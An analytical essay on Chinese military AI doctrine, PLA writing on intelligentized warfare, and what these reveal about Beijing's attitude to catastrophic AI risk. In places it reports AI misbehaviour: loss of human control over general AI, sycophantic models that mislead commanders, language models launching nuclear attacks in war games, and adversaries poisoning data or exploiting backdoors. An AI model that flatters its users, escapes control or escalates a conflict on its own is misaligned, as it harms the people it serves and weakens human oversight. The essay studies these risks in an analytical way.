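# Chinese military AI doctrine and weapons diplomacy as evidence of China's attitude to catastrophic AI risk

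## What military conduct can show about attitudes to catastrophic AI risk

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is building artificial intelligence (AI) into its weapons, command systems and influence operations. PLA writers call the war they expect "intelligentized" warfare, the third phase of a modernization that began with machinery and moved on to networks. Chinese diplomats have called for limits on autonomous weapons, and in recent years China's leaders have begun to speak about catastrophic AI risk, meaning the risk that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control through accident, misuse or escalation. Western analysts who want to know how seriously China takes that risk often look to its military record.

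China is pursuing military AI while also speaking publicly about the risks of advanced AI. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, in *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), examined thousands of PLA procurement requests and found the PLA prototyping AI that can pilot uncrewed combat vehicles, track ships, and find and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. In *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes President Xi Jinping telling a forum that year that "we must" keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control". Carnegie Endowment (2025) also observed heavy investment in AI alongside more concrete talk of catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems.

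### The inference

This section examines the argument that, because China arms itself with AI and keeps its options open in weapons talks, its leaders must put advantage before safety, and outsiders should therefore discount their stated worry about catastrophic AI risk.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that Beijing likes the idea of AI arms control because it "intends to cheat" and because it is behind in some areas and would gain if everyone else slowed down. Dodge and Hochberg think China will join an agreement only so far as its leaders expect a comparative advantage from it.

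Most analysts have been more guarded. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, noted that on 13 April 2018 China's delegation in Geneva said it wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and that the Chinese air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms the same day. She concluded only that the diplomacy was unlikely to stop Beijing from building such weapons. Jinghan Zeng, a professor who gave evidence to the UK Parliament, saw only "a slight contradiction" between China's calls for a ban and its encouragement of military AI.

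*Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is the most careful early treatment of this question. It draws on four trips to China in the second half of 2018. The paper grants that developing and exporting ever more autonomous weapons "runs counter" to China's stated wish to avoid an AI arms race. It denies that this alone proves insincerity, because states have often lamented arms races while competing hard in them. It finds a better sign of insincerity in April 2018, when China defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly that the ban looked useless.

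Even if he was right about that, the argument works only if worry about autonomous weapons and worry about catastrophic AI risk are the same, or at least tend to go together. Otherwise, evidence that a government is insincere about autonomous weapons is not evidence about its attitude to catastrophic risk.

### Three kinds of concern

A government can worry about military AI because of the laws of war, including whether a weapon can tell a soldier from a civilian and who answers for an unlawful killing. Kania notes that China raised the first question in its 2018 position paper on autonomous weapons. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, finds that Beijing voices strong humanitarian principles while leaving itself room for autonomous weapons under human supervision.

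Worry about unreliable weapons and escalation is different, and a commander with no interest in humanitarian law may feel it keenly. A drone that misfires, or that starts a fight nobody ordered, harms the side that owns it. One Chinese official told the author of the CNAS paper that AI "will lower the threshold of military action", since states that risk no casualties may attack more readily. The worry can also be mundane. The Chinese defence experts whose writings CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* surveys doubt that the PLA can develop trustworthy AI systems, and they find its testing and technical standards too weak. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.)

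Another fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a highly capable general AI system. Such a system need not be a weapon. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report for a conference run by China's internet regulator. The report's contributors warn of loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and of risks to "even human survival".

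These worries are easy to confuse because both are called "loss of control". In PLA texts the phrase usually refers to a weapon or a command system, while AI safety researchers usually use it for a highly capable general system. Some statements mix the two. According to The Truth International's *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms*, a second-hand account that deserves some caution, a Chinese official named Jiang insisted on human control over AI weapons and in the same remarks warned of a future like the film *The Terminator*.

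Concern about military AI is different from concern about superintelligence. A drone that recognizes tanks runs on narrow software, and a government could buy a hundred thousand of them and still fear superintelligence, or renounce them all on humanitarian grounds without considering superintelligence. The two attitudes are probably connected to some degree. Leaders who will not give up any advantage to make weapons safer may be no more willing to give one up for the safety of AI in general, and a military that wants the most capable general systems for itself would link the two questions directly. The last possibility has some basis. *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* reports that in January 2025 the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, gave a full page to an article on war and artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks. But inferring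 one attitude from the other still requires an argument, which writers who make the inference rarely give.

### Who speaks for China

"China" in these debates may mean Xi Jinping, a colonel at a military academy, or a diplomat in Geneva, and their statements do not carry equal authority.

The Communist Party leadership has the final say. The PLA is the Party's army and answers to it through the Central Military Commission. Xi heads both the Party and the commission, and *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes intelligentization as one of his top priorities. Ministries and the army have to follow the direction set by formal Party decisions, and Xi uses speeches to signal to officials what he wants from them. The leadership has endorsed caution about AI as well as its military use. Carnegie Endowment (2024) points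 to the decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee in July 2024, which stressed the need for a regulatory body focused on AI safety, and to a study guide, edited by Xi and three senior advisers, which tied AI safety to national security. The State Council's 2017 AI plan, quoted by CNAS, also combines the two, calling for AI to become "quickly embedded" in defence innovation and for deeper international cooperation on AI rules.

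Outsiders see little PLA material that has the force of an order. They rely mostly on textbooks and journal articles from its academies, pieces in *PLA Daily*, officers' speeches and procurement notices. An academy textbook is a fair guide to what the PLA teaches its officers. Official editors approve newspaper articles, but the articles are still their writers' arguments and do not set policy. A procurement notice is better evidence of intent because it shows a plan to spend money, but it does not show whether the system ever worked or reached a unit. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress, warned that open information about AI systems actually in PLA service was sparse. Brookings (2020) had reached much the same conclusion.

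The foreign ministry conducts the diplomacy through its arms control department. Its official position papers publicly commit China to a negotiating stance, but the ministry does not command the armed forces. Kania suspected "daylight" between the diplomats and the army. She pointed to a 2011 PLA dictionary that defines an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets, a far broader class than the one the diplomats described in 2018. She added that the PLA has traditionally treated international law as something to use against an opponent, so a position paper may serve purposes that its text does not disclose.

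Chinese scholars and company executives speak for themselves, though Western writers often quote them as "China". Their views vary so much that an analyst who quotes them selectively could support very different conclusions about Beijing. Zeng Yi, an executive at a large Chinese defence company, told a Beijing forum in 2018 that on future battlegrounds "there will be no people fighting", according to CNAS. A different Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough, according to MIRI.

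### The forums

Much of the diplomatic evidence comes from three places, one of which is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes it as an umbrella treaty to which states add protocols, each banning or restricting a kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a measure, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains.

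A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the CCW has met since 2017 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which are, roughly, weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. In November 2026 the CCW's parties gave the group two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

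The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are separate from the treaty. Governments held them in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026, and each produced a non-binding text that states could endorse or decline. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), an agency report from the Seoul summit, could lead readers to draw a conclusion about China's attitude to catastrophic AI risk from the headline alone.

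### A test for each piece of evidence

An action is evidence of an attitude only to the extent that people without that attitude would have acted differently. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, quantifies this using odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. "Even odds" means a probability of 50%.

*posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence if leaders are seriously concerned) / P(evidence if they are not)*

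The prior odds are what an analyst believed before she saw the evidence, and the posterior odds are what she should believe afterwards. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is near 1, her odds should barely change. Evidence is diagnostic if its ratio is far from 1 in either direction. "Seriously concerned" also needs a meaning that conduct could in principle reveal, so here it means that the leaders would give up some real military or economic advantage to lower the risk.

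Suppose she starts at even odds. Nobody has measured the probabilities in the table; they are invented only to show how the rule behaves.

| Conduct | Probability if concerned | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Belief in serious concern, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funds military AI | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.92 | about 48% |
| Backs a ban on development | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 | about 91% |
| Does not back such a ban | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.82 | about 45% |

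In the top row, 0.90 divided by 0.98 gives odds of 0.92 to 1, and 0.92 divided by 1.92 is 48%. The funding moves her estimate by only two points because 0.90 is so close to 0.98. The 0.90 is high because leaders who fear losing control of AI can also fear losing a war. Stokes reports that Chinese experts worry about American AI finding China's nuclear forces, which is a reason to arm whatever one thinks about superintelligence. The United States has similar programmes and acts on similar motives.

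A ban on development would be stronger evidence of concern, because it requires a sacrifice that an unconcerned government has little reason to make. It would put the odds that the government is concerned at 10 to 1, or 91%. The absence of a ban is only weak evidence of unconcern, because on these numbers most concerned governments would not adopt one either, as the last row shows.

Many pieces of weak evidence against Beijing can add up, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Ten items with a ratio of 0.92 each would lower the probability that China's leaders are concerned about catastrophic AI risk from 50% to about 30%. This calculation assumes that the items are independent of one another, both if the leaders are concerned and if they are not. But a drone contract, a parade of drones and an academy article praising drones may all follow from one decision to modernize, in which case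 they count for little more than one item.

The answer also depends on which worry the evidence is meant to test. A government might back a ban on developing autonomous weapons because it cares about the laws of war, without thinking about superintelligence. So if the hypothesis is that the government worries about highly capable AI, 0.02 is too low for the chance that an unworried government would back the ban. Raising it to 0.10, also an invented figure, lowers the ratio from 10 to 2 and her belief from 91% to 67%.

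A speech, like a drone, is weak evidence of China's attitude to catastrophic AI risk if China had reason to produce it whatever its attitude. The China Media Project observes that Beijing, Brussels and Washington are competing for the high ground in AI governance, so a Chinese leader has reason to warn an international audience about loss of control whether or not it worries him. A study guide for Party officials is harder to explain as diplomacy, so it should count as somewhat stronger evidence.

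Finally, some of the disagreement is about the prior odds. Dodge and Hochberg draw much of their case from China's record on trade agreements, German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet cheating on arms control. This history belongs in the prior odds because it is not evidence from China's military use of AI. Suppose it persuades one analyst to start at 10%, and learning that China funds military AI lowers her estimate to 9%. A colleague who starts at 50% and gives the funding the same weight ends at 48%, so the two remain almost as far apart as before.

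## Intelligentized warfare in PLA doctrine

On 18 October 2017 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's 19th Congress that the PLA would "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". Chinese officers and academics have argued in print about what the term means ever since. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan 2021), a study for the American research organization CNA, reviewed 52 Chinese articles from the three years after the speech and found no agreed definition. One of the few definitions it found describes using AI to "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence" throughout a military system.

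Intelligentization is the latest step in a series. Mechanization replaced human strength with engines, and a mechanized army tried to move farther and destroy more of the enemy's tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatization, which began in the 1990s, connected those machines through networks, so that winning came to depend on gathering information and keeping it from the enemy. Intelligentization gives software some of the judgement that people still exercise in a networked force. For example, besides a network that quickly carries a radar picture to an officer, an intelligentized force would have software that interprets the picture and proposes targets.

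The PLA is pursuing mechanization, informatization and intelligentization at the same time. In 2020 the defence ministry claimed that the PLA had "basically achieved mechanization" and made significant progress with informatization, so the PLA started on the third stage before it had finished the second.

### What the leadership has endorsed

In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote that intelligent warfare was on the horizon and conceded that the PLA still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. In October 2020 the Party's Central Committee announced a goal for 2027 that includes speeding up the "integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. In his report to the 2022 Party Congress, Xi told the PLA to "study and grasp" the patterns of informatized and intelligent warfare. In October 2025 the Central Committee repeated the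 call for integrated development in its guidance for the next five-year plan.

These statements are the most authoritative in the public record, and they are very short. They commit the PLA to military AI without settling how much a machine may decide.

Outsiders cannot read most of the guidance that would settle this question. The Department of War's latest annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), explains that the Central Military Commission sets "military strategic guidelines" on what wars to prepare for and how to fight them. The commission does not publish these guidelines. The PLA's foundational doctrine is a joint operations outline, released on a trial basis in November 2020. The PLA is now supplementing it with dozens of texts for particular commands and services. The previous generation of doctrine dated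 from 1999.

Western writers who discuss "PLA doctrine" on AI are therefore often citing less binding texts, such as the *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defence University. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025), a commentary by an American doctoral student, calls the 2020 edition a "decisive doctrinal turn" that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. But "codifying" overstates what a textbook does. The university also published editions in 2015 and 2017, while the PLA was still using its 1999 doctrine, so a new edition does not necessarily mean that the rules for fighting have changed.

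### How AI would work in battle

PLA writers mainly hope to gain speed from AI. Several borrow the American strategist John Boyd's "OODA loop", in which a fighter observes, orients himself, decides and acts, and whoever completes the loop faster leaves his opponent responding to a situation that has already changed. Informatization made reports travel faster. The writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample expect AI to shorten the whole loop, including the decision, and some predict decisions in milliseconds.

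A version of intelligentized warfare has reached the PLA's operational planning. The PLA's "core operational concept" is Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, which PLA writers began to discuss in 2021. According to the Department of War, a network of sensors and command systems would feed data to AI, which would help commanders find weak points in how American forces operate. Commanders would then combine land, sea, air, space and cyber forces against those points.

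An army that relies on data can be attacked through that data. PLA writers describe feeding an opponent false data, tampering with the programs in its command systems, and seizing control of its machines by electronic attack. One cites Russian troops at an air base in Syria who took over six of thirteen attacking drones. Others would use fabricated sounds and images to mislead commanders or wear down a population's will to fight, which the PLA calls cognitive warfare. Some PLA writers acknowledge that the same methods would work against the PLA's own AI.

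The sampled articles discuss swarms more than any other unmanned operation. Thousands of cheap drones would coordinate among themselves, some scouting or jamming while others attack, until the defender has used up his expensive missiles. A writer in *Study Times*, a Party newspaper, expects both sides to have swarms and foresees "wars of attrition of swarms". Another writer suggests placing autonomous weapons near their targets in advance, to wait for the moment to attack.

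The "command brain" is more ambitious than the swarm, which needs AI to fly and find targets. A command brain would follow an entire battle and advise a headquarters on what to do, or perhaps eventually make some of the decisions. The idea predates Xi's speech. In 2015 Liu Zhong, of the PLA's National University of Defence Technology, was already promoting an "external brain" for commanders. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025), a study for the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), an American think tank, finds that PLA researchers see AI-enabled command as central to intelligentized war and as the next development after AI in weapons, though they think it is a long way off.

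One reason is that the PLA has not fought a war in decades, so it has little combat data for a machine to learn from. Its researchers hope that better simulations will train officers and also produce training data for the brain. They also see obstacles in untrustworthy data sets, a shortage of skilled people, bias, unreliability and political risk.

Nouwens suggests that politics could also push the leadership toward AI-enabled command. If corruption persists among senior officers, the leadership might use AI to bypass people it suspects of disloyalty. She does not claim that anyone in Beijing has proposed this. The motive is plausible, since corruption investigations had reached the Central Military Commission by early 2025, and the Department of War judges that the removals have reduced the leadership's confidence in its commanders. A leader in that position might give software more authority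 than a professional soldier would. He would also need to be sure that it obeyed him, and Mayer points out that the Party's insistence on "absolute leadership" of the armed forces would have to cover their AI.

Nouwens warns that AI-enabled command would probably raise the risk of escalation, because it would be harder to understand how the PLA had reached a decision and what data it had used. This is the part of the concept closest to the loss of control that worries AI safety researchers.

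### Who decides when combat outruns people

The American analyst Elsa Kania brought Western readers the phrase "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for people to make the decisions. Several of the articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan read contain the idea. One author foresees a battlefield that "the human brain can no longer quickly accommodate and efficiently process". Another cites the 2016 victory of Google's AlphaGo program over the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol, and concludes that neural networks will eventually take people "out of the loop". This author expects people to support the decisions of machines, the reverse of their present roles.

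This was a minority view. Most of the writers wanted people to stay in command, and 34 of the 52 articles discussed humans and machines working as a team. One writer said total autonomy for machines would be "a disaster for the whole human race" and insisted that commanders at every level must personally make decisions and issue combat orders.

But "human control" means very different things in these articles. Two authors would have people choose targets, assign missions and define success, and AI-enabled weapons would then scout, strike and assess the damage by themselves. In another version, people build the weapons and plan the operation but may play no direct part in the fighting. A Western analyst who counts articles in favour of human control will include all of these, even though some describe weapons that many diplomats in Geneva would call autonomous. Pollpeter and Kerrigan conclude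 that most writers want firm control at the strategic level and only limited control at the tactical level.

The writers' reasons also make the reassuring passages weaker evidence of concern about catastrophic AI risk. Many follow Marx and Mao in holding that people, not weapons, decide wars. They argue that machines calculate well but lack cunning, daring and political conviction. A writer trained in that tradition would probably have said the same about tanks. Believing that human commanders win battles is different from fearing that people might lose control of a machine. The writer who warned of disaster for the human race does seem to have had that fear, but he was only one of dozens.

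### What the PLA has in service

Much less of this exists than a reader of the articles might expect. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the Pentagon's latest report finds that in 2024 China continued to invest in AI for unmanned systems, intelligence gathering and analysis, decision support, cyber operations and "information campaigns". These categories closely match the concept, but investment is an early stage of development.

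The sensors are the most advanced part. By the end of 2024 China had more than 500 satellites capable of surveillance and reconnaissance, and the Department of War reports that the PLA is investing in and fielding technology that lets low-orbit satellites detect and track objects automatically. The PLA also uses drones regularly. During a large exercise around Taiwan in October 2024, a drone unit of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, supplied reconnaissance. It is unclear from this how autonomous the drones were, since remotely piloted aircraft could have done the same reconnaissance.

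Command is the PLA's weak point. In a missile campaign against Taiwan, it would have to find out what each strike had destroyed before ordering another. The Department of War expects it to struggle to do this quickly because the services would need complicated coordination. Some PLA writers predict decisions in milliseconds, but that speed would help little if damage reports arrived late.

At the parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed aircraft, large underwater drones and ground robots, some of them in public for the first time. The parade showed that Chinese industry can build these vehicles and that the leadership wants foreigners to know it. It did not show which units had received them or whether any could select a target without an operator.

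The PLA appears to have made progress since then. SANA's *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية.. جبهة جديدة في سباق التفوق العسكري*, a report by Syria's state news agency, summarizes part of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). By this second-hand account, PLA exercises in 2026 used AI to recognize targets and divide fire among weapons, and software to support command decisions. China also showed a drone swarm called Atlas and the Jiutian, a large drone that can launch smaller ones. If the summary is accurate, AI targeting has reached training with troops. SANA also reports that Chinese researchers complain of lacking enough varied, real-world data to train unmanned systems to recognize what their sensors detect.

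Nouwens concludes that researchers cannot accurately measure how far AI has spread through the PLA. She suggests watching Chinese civilian decision-making software instead, reasoning that it would probably succeed before a military version worked. The evidence so far indicates that satellites and drones are in service, AI targeting and decision aids are in development or trials, and a command brain remains an aspiration.

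### From ambition to attitude

Like many Western readers of this material, Mayer infers that Beijing "faces fewer limits" than Washington and can therefore deploy AI faster and with more risk. He extends this to AGI, suggesting that China might field immature systems earlier than democracies would.

He offers little evidence that the limits are missing. For contrast, he cites NATO's summary of its AI strategy and a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which set out what Western governments have promised to do but cannot show what rules the PLA follows. The Central Military Commission keeps its most important guidance secret, so the lack of a published Chinese rule is weak evidence that no rule exists. He may still be right that the PLA is less restrained, but showing it would take evidence about Chinese practice, such as commanders fielding a system after it failed its tests.

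China's ambition and spending in military AI are weak evidence that its leaders are indifferent to catastrophic risk, because worried leaders would also have wanted to keep up with the Americans. PLA thinkers developed the concept of intelligentized warfare partly by studying US programmes. They followed the Pentagon's "third offset", a plan from the mid-2010s to preserve America's military lead with autonomy and other new technology, and borrowed the terms humans "in", "on" and "out of" the loop from American debates. In October 2017 Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, described intelligentization as an opportunity to overtake on a bend, as a racing driver does.

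The American influence explains why the PLA wants these systems. But the PLA could copy the US military's ambitions without copying its testing rules, so the influence does not show that the PLA will be at least as careful with the systems as the US military.

Some of the writing on first strikes is harder to explain away. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found authors who expect AI to make surprise attacks easier, and one who called the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" of war. Others predicted that cheap robots would make war more likely by reducing its financial cost and casualties, and by giving weaker countries a chance against stronger ones. The Department of War also sees growing comfort with escalation in recent PLA writing on strategy. Authors who recommend a weapon they expect to make war more likely have accepted some of that risk, which is evidence that they aren't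 worried about escalation.

This is weaker evidence against the PLA as a whole, because its writers disagree. Some writers in the sample rejected the prediction of more frequent wars, arguing that AI weapons could be as destructive as nuclear ones. PLA strategists also strongly emphasize "war control", meaning control over the timing, pace and scale of a conflict from peacetime through to war. A general who plans to escalate in careful steps has a selfish reason to want weapons that stop on command.

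*PLA Daily* published 69% of the 52 articles in the sample. Authors at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's top institute for military science, wrote just over a quarter of the 52, and their views deserve more attention than most. Others deserve less, such as one who claimed, citing unnamed media reports, that American forces had used a brain-control weapon to make Iraqi insurgents surrender in 2007 and that Russia had developed a "zombie gun". Pollpeter and Kerrigan caution that the articles may not represent official policy and often pass over technical problems. But the articles should not all be dismissed, because official outlets chose to print them and officers read them.

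Even a perfect record of these texts would reveal little about attitudes to highly capable general AI. The 2020 textbook and the 52 articles predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they were not written about the large general models that now dominate the debate about catastrophic risk.

That separation may not last. The *PLA Daily* article of January 2025 on war and AGI was an early sign of military interest in general systems. Baptista (2026) reports in the Reuters story *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers have used leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence. A command brain would be an obvious use for the most capable general model the PLA could get. If the leadership gave such a model real authority over its forces, a PLA officer's worry about losing control of a command system would also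 be a safety researcher's worry about losing control of a general AI.

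## What PLA writers say can go wrong

*PLA Daily*, the PLA's own newspaper, often warns about AI. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reported that an article in the newspaper on New Year's Eve 2024 insisted that AI must enhance human decisions on the battlefield and never replace them. In June 2026, according to the South China Morning Post, another article called sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users even when the users are wrong, a "severe threat" to the military. Some analysts take such warnings as a sign of real caution, but an army may also publish them because it has bought AI that doesn't work yet and wants it fixed.

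### How the surveys were done

Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's army, read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. His study, *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, appeared in the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. He found that 132 of the articles mentioned military AI. Forty discussed its use in commanders' decisions, 27 in unmanned weapons, 14 in influencing what people think and feel, and 10 in keeping track of the battlefield.

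Takagi says "many" of the articles raise dangers that include unmanned weapons getting out of control, malfunctions caused by biased training data, unintended first strikes, and operations that move faster than political leaders can decide. He did not count how many articles raised each danger. He concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of the dangers and that its list resembles the one American writers give.

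A CSET researcher used more specialized material, reading 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrating on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA officers and academics wrote 20 of these, defence-industry engineers and researchers 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation. The obstacles concern data, cyber security, sensors, communications, technical standards, testing and the trustworthiness of AI.

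CSET gives no count for each obstacle either, but it does report that a majority of the scholars it cites think the new technologies could harm strategic stability, for example by encouraging pre-emptive strikes. Its table of worries about trustworthiness has eight entries on explainability, meaning whether people can tell why an AI system reached a result, and two on controllability. The entries are examples, so they do not show how many writers have each worry.

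CSET chose the 59 papers because they discussed obstacles, so we cannot tell from them how common doubt is among Chinese defence experts. CSET also treated recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness, because openly criticizing the PLA can damage a career in China. This is sensible, but some of the doubts in the study are therefore CSET's inferences.

Wang and colleagues reached a rather different result from more recent texts. They reviewed more than 100 articles published from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 journals and in news media such as *PLA Daily*. They found much discussion of poor data, untrained users and enemy deception, but little of escalation or AI that acts beyond human control.

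Wang and colleagues' choice of journals probably explains much of the difference. Several, such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, publish engineering research, and engineers writing about missile guidance have little reason to discuss the loss of human control. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the PLA may confine sensitive subjects to classified journals or leave them to civilian experts. *PLA Daily* printed a long article on these subjects midway through the period they studied.

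### Systems that fail or that the enemy deceives

Most of the problems this literature describes would only make a weapon work badly. CSET researchers doubt that exercises can make up for the PLA's lack of combat data, because they are smaller and less intense than real fighting. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complain that the military still records some data on paper and seldom digitizes it. Even a war might help less than expected, because combat data come without labels and enemy camouflage makes it hard to establish afterwards what a sensor saw.

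Language models bring other problems. Some of the *PLA Daily* writers in Takagi's sample point out that a model such as ChatGPT predicts the next word from its training data, so it can only guess on military questions outside those data. Researchers in the later survey worry about mistakes so unlike human ones that operators fail to notice them. They also fear "information cocoons", in which a commander considers only the explanations and options that the AI presents. Sycophancy would make this worse, since the model would offer options the commander already liked.

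An enemy could cause many of the same failures on purpose. PLA writers expect opponents to exploit software backdoors as well as supply false data. PLA-affiliated writers in CSET's sample cite a 2011 cyberattack on American Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base as evidence that even the most advanced militaries are vulnerable. Others expect attacks on the computing centres and power plants that AI depends on.

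These failures bear on catastrophic risk mainly when they set off something larger, such as a false warning that starts a war.

Fixing one problem can also make another worse. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, and underwater vehicles can barely communicate over long distances. Some of the PLA writers CSET studied want better networks. Others would give the machines more autonomy so they can operate without a link, which would make them more useful in battle but harder to recall.

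### Systems that escalate a crisis

Escalation matters to catastrophic risk because a war between nuclear powers could cause mass death even if the AI systems involved were not especially capable. The *PLA Daily* writers describe how an unmanned weapon could strike first by mistake, or military operations could outpace the politicians who are supposed to direct them, and the crisis could escalate before anyone can stop it. The writers in CSET's study add that a government can never be sure its networks are free of intruders. Because cyberattacks work quickly, it might use its weapons for fear of losing them to one. Some extend this fear to nuclear command systems.

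Several Chinese writers blame the United States for the danger. Shi Haiming, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology, and two co-authors warned that autonomous weapons would make it easier for "an individual hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. The civilian scholars Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) argue that American military AI programmes raise the risk of pre-emptive nuclear strikes and of an arms race. They recommend that China greatly improve its ability to fight intelligentized wars and promote global rules for military AI.

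CSET similarly found that writers in its sample repeatedly called AI a "double-edged sword" but still appeared to favour building it, because they thought it gave the PLA its best chance of winning.

### Systems that escape command

*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes that Chinese writing has no established definition of "loss of control" for AI. It distinguishes between a system no longer following rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to steer and manage it. A drone that attacks the wrong village because of a software fault is out of control in the first sense. People could lose control in the second sense even if the system works extremely well.

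The 2023 *PLA Daily* articles are mostly about faults and weapons. One writer wants designers and manufacturers to prevent flaws, and warns against removing a weapon completely from human control. Others fear that a machine with no ethics or understanding of the laws of war might kill innocent people indiscriminately, so they would keep a human "in the loop". CSET's sample includes a broader worry that people may be unable to fully control AI systems, which could endanger society.

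*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), which *PLA Daily* printed on 21 January 2025, goes much further. Both authors belong to the joint operations college of the National Defence University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu Xiaofeng was a major general and designed the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system.

Rong and Hu doubt that AGI will make wars rarer by helping leaders judge their enemies correctly. It would prevent some mistakes, they write, but it is opaque and nobody has experience of using it in war. Leaders who trust its predictions might also become overconfident. Rong and Hu expect AGI to favour the attacker, which would make striking first the best defence, and they think countries that lag behind may field immature AGI weapons.

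Rong and Hu then describe a dilemma. If an army doesn't let AGI fire weapons, AGI will deter the army's enemies much less. If it does, human lives will depend on a machine. They mention an experiment in which large language models playing a war game launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral posture. They also cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said he had never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one. They leave open whether people could control a powerful AGI, but say that AI must remain under human control and be "aligned" to human values.

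The translator used AI assistance to produce the English version and then edited it, so a single word such as "aligned" is weak evidence of what Rong and Hu meant. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean AI with many ordinary uses. According to the translator, Rong and Hu spell out the Chinese term once and then write "AGI" in English letters. That choice, and the passages on Hinton and superintelligence, make it fairly clear that they mean systems that could match or surpass people.

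AI safety researchers share this fear, which here appeared in a newspaper for Chinese soldiers. The article's recommendations are much milder than its questions. Rong and Hu want the PLA to "boldly embrace" AGI but stay cautious, study it and strengthen oversight. Their top priorities are learning to work with AGI and guarding against an enemy's surprise attack with it. They do not propose slowing AGI down or keeping it out of any part of the armed forces. In a note after the article, the editor writes that nobody can halt technological development. The translator found no visible follow-up in later PLA writing, which turned to practical matters such as using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

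### Systems that weaken the Party's control

Wang and colleagues found no PLA article specifically about developing "politically reliable" AI, even though the PLA belongs to the Communist Party and other parts of the Chinese government had issued several rules on AI-generated content. They suggest that the PLA may take political reliability for granted. Another possible explanation is that officers avoid the subject in print because raising it would imply that the Party could lose control of its army.

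In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, a study of *PLA Daily* for the website War on the Rocks, Lim (2026) reports that the newspaper's writers justify human command by arguing that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. Lim calls this justification "strikingly professional rather than political", but adds that the newspaper is the official organ of the Central Military Commission, which limits what its articles can reveal about professional opinion.

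Foreign analysts have been more willing than PLA writers to discuss politics. An article from the Royal Australian Air Force argues that Xi's purges have removed experienced commanders, that China increasingly relies on AI to compensate, and that political pressure distorts the data the AI needs. For example, if a unit tried to please its superiors by exaggerating its readiness, any software that used its reports would also be working from false information.

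The Party demands obedience even from its AI, but this offers only limited protection. Software that obeyed Xi perfectly could still escalate a crisis, especially if it replaced officers who might have questioned an order.

### Caution or engineering

The warnings about failure and deception are weak evidence that the PLA is cautious, because an army that only wanted its weapons to work would be about as likely to publish them as one that worried about catastrophe.

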